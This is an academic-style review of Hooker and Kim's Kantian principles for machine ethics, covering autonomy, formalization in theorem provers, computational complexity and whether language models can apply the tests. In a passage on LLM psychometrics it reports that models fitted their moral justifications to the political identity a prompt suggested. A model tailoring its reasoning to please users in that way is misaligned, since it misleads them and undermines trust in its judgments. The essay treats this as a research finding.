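The proposal also depends on the universality of reason, which is plausible. If convenience justifies my lie but not yours, there must be some relevant difference between us, and my stated reasons should include it. But Hooker and Kim draw the stronger conclusion that when I lie for convenience, "I decide that everyone should lie whenever deception is convenient."

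Judging that an action would be justified is different from deciding that it should happen. A chess player can accept that the opponent has equally good reasons for trying to win, and still try to win. Similarly, a thief could grant that anyone in the same position would be justified in stealing, while counting on most people not to do it. Hooker and Kim acknowledge that one person's lie does not make others lie. They claim only that the liar's reasons are inconsistent with the assumption that everyone with those reasons lies. But the liar may ask why the reasons must be consistent with an assumption known to be false.

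The argument for respecting autonomy involves the same step, since it holds that anyone who overrides another person's plans endorses the defeat of their own. The chess player accepts something similar without contradiction. In 2018 Hooker and Kim offered an additional premise, that a set of rules for agents in general is rational only if none of the rules interferes with another. This premise would justify the step, but the brie case casts doubt on it. Both guests have a good reason to take the slice, only one can have it, and neither seems irrational. A Kantian can reply that choosing for a reason is choosing for everyone. Hooker and his co-authors cite O'Neill's reconstruction of Kant for this view, but their papers do not argue for it well enough to persuade someone who doubts it.

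### Is the agent the programmer or the machine?

In 2018 Hooker and Kim applied their principles to the human programmer, because they did not regard machines as autonomous enough to have obligations of their own. In 2019 they considered truly autonomous machines. They argued that an action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons can explain it, that reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and that ethical principles are conditions of coherence. It follows that an autonomous action cannot be unethical. A machine that turned on its makers would be independent of human control but, by definition, not truly autonomous.

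These positions are compatible, because the 2019 article still applies the principles to the designer until a machine qualifies as an agent. But the 2019 argument uses "coherent" both for reasons that explain behavior and for reasons that pass the ethical tests. Wanting a watch and expecting to get away with stealing it explains a theft, even though the plan fails the generalization principle. If only reasons that passed the ethical tests could explain behavior, no thief's reasons could explain a theft. Hooker accepts that unethical behavior is not really action, and recommends giving up the idea of responsibility and treating punishment as a way to encourage better conduct. The argument classifies dangerous machines without showing how to avoid building them. Hooker and Kim reply that a better concept of autonomy has to come before the engineering.

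Ryan Tonkens raised a general objection to Kantian machines in 2009, nine years before Hooker and Kim's first paper. White presents it as a dilemma in *Autonomous Reboot*. If engineers fail to build a machine that is rational and free in Kant's sense, they have built a tool that will always need human direction. If they succeed, they have violated Kant's ethics by creating a rational being merely as a means to their own ends. They would also owe it rights and status like those of a human being, which Tonkens assumed machine ethicists would not want to grant. A free agent must also be able to act immorally, while machine ethics aims for machines that always act well. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* similarly concludes that people cannot morally want robots to be genuine moral agents.

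Hooker and Kim's 2018 position avoids the dilemma because it does not require the machine to be a Kantian agent. Sanwoolu defends a similar approach by comparing a machine to a child who tells the truth out of obedience. The child does the right thing without understanding the principle behind it, and a machine could follow Kant's test in the same way.

The dilemma applies to the 2019 position, and Hooker accepts much of what Tonkens thought machine ethicists would reject. He holds that people should not lie to an autonomous household robot for convenience, or throw it away because they want a new one, even if this leads to a growing population of obsolete machines. He also denies that an agent must have been able to do otherwise. Suppose a robot leaves the dishes unwashed and explains that its mechanic found rust in its joints and advised it to stay away from water. If it can routinely give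 reasons like this, its owner can rationally regard it as an agent, even if the owner could have predicted its behavior from the program.

*Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* (Battaglia, 2026) sets a higher standard for autonomy but does not discuss Hooker and Kim. For Battaglia, autonomy depends on relationships in which people hold one another accountable. An agent must be able to commit itself to its reasons and answer to others for them, so producing an explanation on request is not enough. Battaglia concludes that no machine can be autonomous in this sense, however sophisticated it becomes, but supports this mainly by describing what present systems lack.

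Another objection is that building an autonomous machine treats it merely as a means. White rejects this, arguing that Kant's ethics even requires people to create such machines. Hooker's principles allow a simpler reply, that building a machine cannot interfere with its plans because it has none before it exists. Hooker also sees no loss of autonomy when designers choose a machine's goals. The objection then applies only if one accepts a separate rule against treating rational beings merely as means, which McDonald wants to add.

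## Can the tests be formalized and run by a machine?

Hooker and Kim borrow the symbols of modal logic without giving rules of inference or a semantics. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from premises by fixed rules of inference, could therefore do much less to help someone apply the three principles than the notation suggests.

### What a theorem prover could do

In the bus-stop case, b plans to cross the street if no car is coming, and a plans to pull b back if one is. A prover can easily derive that these conditions contradict each other. To conclude that a respects b's autonomy, the prover must also derive that rationality does not require a to believe that both conditions could hold. This takes three more rules: contradictions are physically impossible, rationality requires agents to believe whatever is provable, and rationality never requires them to believe both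 a statement and its denial. Hooker and Kim would probably accept all three, but someone would have to add them.

The watch theft takes more work. The double arrow in an action plan is not the ordinary "if, then", so a prover cannot infer that people who have the plan, and to whom the reasons apply, will actually steal. Hooker and Kim supply the missing rule in prose, where they say that an agent with a plan has decided to act whenever the reasons apply. Somebody must then add the premises that shops respond to widespread theft by locking up their watches, and that nobody can get away with stealing a locked-up watch. After that the derivation is short, but it depends mainly on the premise about shops, which comes from outside the logic.

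The operator P causes a more serious problem. Hooker and Kim define it as physical possibility, and no law of nature prevents shopkeepers from leaving watches in open cases while everyone steals them. A thief can rationally believe that this is possible, so the formula, read literally, is true and the theft passes the test. Hooker and Kim evidently have in mind what shops would do, not what they could do. But Kim and colleagues need the literal reading in their driving example, where the driver may brake because stopping without a collision is possible, however improbable. A formal semantics would need one reading for both cases, and either reading would reverse the published verdict in one of them.

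### Rules with exceptions

One repair is to read the formula as a claim about what would normally happen. Such claims are open to revision, but in ordinary logic a new premise never removes a conclusion. Suppose a machine infers that drivers would ignore overused sirens, and is then given the premise that the city fines anyone who fails to make way. It should withdraw its conclusion. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic.

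Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, warned that a Kantian machine might need such reasoning and worried that a bare consistency test might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. According to McDonald, Powers later pointed out that Kant supplements the test with general principles that allow exceptions, and that it is unclear how to put these into a form a machine can compute. McDonald adds that Kim and colleagues offer no such principles.

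Exceptions are a reason to choose a different logic, but they don't rule out logic. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, describe a programming method with rules of the form "conclude this if these things are true and those can be safely assumed false". They report that other researchers have already used it to formalize the categorical imperative. Hooker and Kim could keep their principles and use a method like this for the predictions those principles depend on.

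### Which description is the true one?

A universalization test applies to a description of an action, so almost any action can pass if it is described narrowly enough, a problem known as tailoring. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh 2022) gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." Few people have that name, so lying would still work if all of them did it.

The same thing can happen with Hooker and Kim's ambulance driver, who is late for an appointment with the boss. A plan that mentions the boss and the heavy traffic passes, because these circumstances are so rare that the driver could still get away with it if every driver did the same. A plan that covers every important appointment fails, because the city would crack down. Hooker and Kim therefore evaluate only the maximal plan. Formally, if C ⇒ A is the agent's plan, then no version with stricter conditions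 counts as the agent's plan.

This rule eliminates the narrow versions once somebody knows the true plan, but it does not identify that plan. Asking whether the driver would also use the siren to pick up the children exposes a driver who is just making an excuse, but not one who is so afraid of the boss that only the boss matters. For that driver the narrow description is accurate, and the generalization principle permits using the siren.

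The question is harder for machines because an ambulance's software contains only the conditions its programmers wrote. If its rule mentions the boss, the software may contain no broader reason behind that rule. Hooker and Kim look instead to the programmer's reasons, so a manufacturer could be left to certify its own motives.

They also say that their method requires human judgment "only in matters of fact". Singh discusses a case that casts doubt on this. Critics of Kant argue that a man who marries another man to spend his life with him acts on a maxim that would end human reproduction if all men adopted it. Kantians reply that the maxim should begin "When I love a man", and that it then passes the test. Choosing the second description requires understanding what marriage is for, as well as knowing facts about this particular man.

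### Kantian tests in working logics

Singh built a complete formal system on a logic that other researchers had already added to the theorem prover Isabelle. That logic can express "A is obligatory in context B", and Singh added the Formula of Universal Law in about 100 lines of code. A maxim in this system consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. The system prohibits a maxim if the act would no longer achieve the goal once everyone acted on the maxim. Isabelle can then prove that lying is wrong and that joking is permissible, because a joke does not need anyone to believe it. The proof about lying uses the premise that if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody believes it. Singh had to enter this premise by hand, just as somebody would have to enter the shopkeepers' response to theft.

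Singh also wrote eight tests of faithfulness to Kant. They check, among other things, whether obligations can contradict each other and whether the system can prohibit natural acts such as killing, which remain possible however common they become. Singh's system passes all eight. A formalization that Moshe Kroy published in 1976, and that Singh put into Isabelle for comparison, passes two. It was the only rival tested, apart from a control consisting of the underlying logic with no Kantian axiom, which passes none. Singh also used the tests while building the system, so its perfect score is weaker evidence of faithfulness to Kant than it appears.

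Singh made a discovery along the way that better shows the method's value. The Kantian axiom turned out to be inconsistent if it applied to maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast." The axiom therefore has to exclude such maxims, a condition Singh had not found in the philosophical literature. No one can make discoveries like this with Hooker and Kim's formulas until the formulas have rules of inference.

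Olson avoids tailoring by leaving circumstances out of maxims, so each has only an act and a purpose. An agent who wills a maxim must also will a world where everyone with that purpose acts the same way, and the maxim is impermissible if a contradiction follows. Olson derives three prohibitions by hand. A false promise to repay money fails because nobody would believe it. Murdering a rival for a job fails because another candidate would murder you. Never helping others fails because willing anything requires being alive, and nobody stays alive without help. Hooker and Kim's generalization principle cannot yield the third prohibition.

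The proof about promising shows how much exceptions matter. One of its premises is that people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. If even one person has made a false promise, it follows that nobody believes any promise to repay, so an honest borrower would fail the test too. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional abuse and plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few".

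Hooker and Kim could not use Olson's solution to tailoring, because their autonomy principle depends on conditions such as whether a car is coming. The solution is also incomplete, because Olson assumes that somebody has already stated the maxim properly. Olson notes that a murder described as destroying "a collection of cells" might pass, and concedes that choosing the right description probably still takes moral intuition, which Hooker and Kim wanted to do without.

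Neither Singh nor Olson lists Hooker and Kim among their references. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) cites them in one sentence. It formalizes an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim a right to freedom and well-being and grant the same right to every other agent, or else contradict themselves. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller consider Hooker and Kim's approach, along with several others, unable to handle a theory this complex without "significant simplifications". The one danger they give as an example is mishandling duties that arise when someone has violated another duty, such as a duty to apologize for a broken promise. This may not apply to Hooker and Kim, who have no operator for obligation and could write the broken promise into an action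 plan as one of its conditions.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's work on Gewirth is more useful to Hooker and Kim than the citation. Gewirth's argument, like Hooker and Kim's, moves from what one agent must accept to what holds for all agents. Isabelle verified a repaired version in under a second, but only after Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had added premises that Gewirth left unstated, about goodness, interference and what an obligation implies. The step from "I" to "every agent" also required a special definition of validity, under which a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone utters it. A similar exercise could show what Hooker and Kim must assume to get from "my reasons justify this" to "I decide that everyone should do it".

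### Can machines make the judgments?

McDonald's objections in 2022 were mostly about whether AI could apply the tests. Judging what it is rational to believe seemed to require a general intelligence that AI lacked, and working out which conditions an agent takes as justification seemed to require an understanding of psychology. Imagining a world where everyone steals watches went far beyond the pattern recognition that neural networks were good at. McDonald also doubted that a network could calculate the utility of hypothetical scenarios, especially when Kim and colleagues had not defined utility.

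Much of this is now out of date. Language models can readily explain what would happen if every ambulance used its siren at will, or suggest from a short story why the driver turned it on. But they may not reach the same verdict every time. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reviews studies that gave models psychological tests, including moral ones. On the Defining Issues Test, which measures stages of moral reasoning, performance fell substantially when researchers changed the language or the prompt. Simmons found in 2023 that models fitted their moral justifications to whatever political identity the prompt suggested.

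These studies date from 2023 and 2024, so the models they tested are now old, and they did not test universalization. But the failure Simmons found would be especially damaging here, because Hooker and Kim's argument starts from the universality of reason. A model that changes its justification to suit the user's politics violates that universality before it reaches any of the three tests.

*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) suggests how to check for this. If a model gave stable answers across repetitions, that would be evidence of a reliable tendency, and if its answers changed systematically between matched versions of a case, that would show it is sensitive to moral cues. Researchers could give a model the ambulance case with the boss, with the day care and with a real emergency, and see whether its verdict changes only in the emergency. The paper also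 found that several models at first declined to endorse any action in a dilemma, which Hooker and Kim would count as a choice too.

McDonald's worry about utility remains even with better models. Hooker and Kim simply assume a function that measures utility. A model can estimate who would be happier, but somebody still has to decide how to put different people's happiness on one scale.

### What would be expensive to compute?

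Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, examines how the computation needed for ethical reasoning grows with the size of the problem. Computer scientists usually call a problem intractable if the number of steps grows exponentially or faster. Stenseke describes the subject as largely unexplored and analyzes versions of the Golden Rule, planning and strategic games, so the results apply to Hooker and Kim's tests only by analogy.

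Checking one plan against many people need not be slow. Under one version of the Golden Rule, deciding between two actions that affect five preferences of each of eight billion people takes 80 billion steps, which a computer can manage. Knowing those preferences is harder. The autonomy principle requires knowing people's plans, which is also difficult, and those plans often depend on what people expect others to do. Stenseke describes a method in which each agent models the other agents' models of it. With four models at each of four levels, this requires solving 256 planning problems of a type believed to be intractable in the worst case.

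The autonomy principle adds a complication because it protects only ethical plans and defines these recursively. Applying the definition to a fixed list of plans means labeling them so that a plan counts as ethical exactly when it passes the other two principles and interferes with no plan labeled ethical. When interference is always mutual, such a labeling is easy to find, but there can be several. In the case of the two guests and the brie, either guest's plan can be the ethical one, and the definition does not determine which. If interference can be one-way, as Hooker and Kim allowed in 2018, there may be no labeling at all. Suppose Ann's plan interferes with Ben's, Ben's with Cara's and Cara's with Ann's. If Ann's plan is ethical, then Cara's is not, so Ben's is, and so Ann's is not. When interference can be one-way, deciding whether a long list has a consistent labeling is the same as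 deciding whether a graph has what graph theorists call a kernel. That problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

The utilitarian principle can take a great deal of computation to apply when actions combine. Stenseke notes that a salad bar with 30 ingredients allows more than a billion different salads, and a machine choosing among 30 optional steps would face as many plans. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Hooker and Kim require only that an agent be able to rationally believe that no permissible alternative is better. This requirement takes much less computation, but a machine may meet it more easily by not looking for better alternatives. Hooker and Kim do not specify how many alternatives an agent must consider before the belief counts as rational.

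The hardest part may be predicting what would happen if everyone with the same reasons acted on them. Stenseke reports that finding the set of strategies that is stable and best for everyone is intractable in general. Hooker and Kim's test is less demanding because it evaluates a plan that somebody has already proposed. But the world it has to predict may never become stable. If everyone steals whenever it is safe, shops lock up their watches and the thefts stop, but some shops may eventually decide that the locks are a waste of money. Whether the thief's reasons still apply therefore depends on which point in time the test considers.

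In 2018 Hooker and Kim suggested starting with an "ethical blocks world", named after the simplified settings of early AI research. Every agent's plans would be precisely defined, so ethical assessment would require only computation. This setting would be well suited to measuring how often the labeling problem arises, but it would leave out the work of discovering what real people plan and predicting how they would respond.

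### Can learning supply only facts?

The 2021 design uses learning to supply facts and takes its ethics from the principles. McDonald doubts that facts and ethics can be fully separated in this way. Perfect object recognition could distinguish humans from everything else without showing who is a person in the moral sense. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone a person, and Peter Singer would include some animals and exclude some humans. It takes similar moral insight to tell whether someone is treating another person merely as a means. If a neural network has to sort the world into these categories, its output already contains moral judgments.

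Hooker and his co-authors could best reply that these categories belong to the Formula of Humanity, which McDonald wants to add. Their own formulas refer to agents, reasons, plans and utility. Whether someone plans to cross the street depends on that person's reasons, and a machine can look for evidence of those. When the autonomy principle requires knowing whether the plan is ethical, the machine gets the answer from the principles, not from anyone's opinions.

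Rational belief is harder to fit into this picture, because rationality is a standard, not something one observes. The authors can point out that their is-ought argument concerns ethical conclusions, and that standards of good evidence are not ethical premises. Kim and colleagues also wrote in 2019 that ethical principles have to come from a non-empirical source, and they could say the same about principles of rational belief. This is a fair answer, but it means the machine needs a theory of rational belief as well as the three principles.

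The reply is weakest for informed consent, which requires that a patient understand the consequences and have realistic alternatives. Talking with the patient can establish whether they understand, but no one can measure how bad an alternative must be before it is unrealistic. A network trained on cases that hospital staff had marked as valid consent would learn the staff's standard, and the authors object to the Andersons' system for much the same reason. The authors would have to derive their own standard, which the three formulas don't provide.
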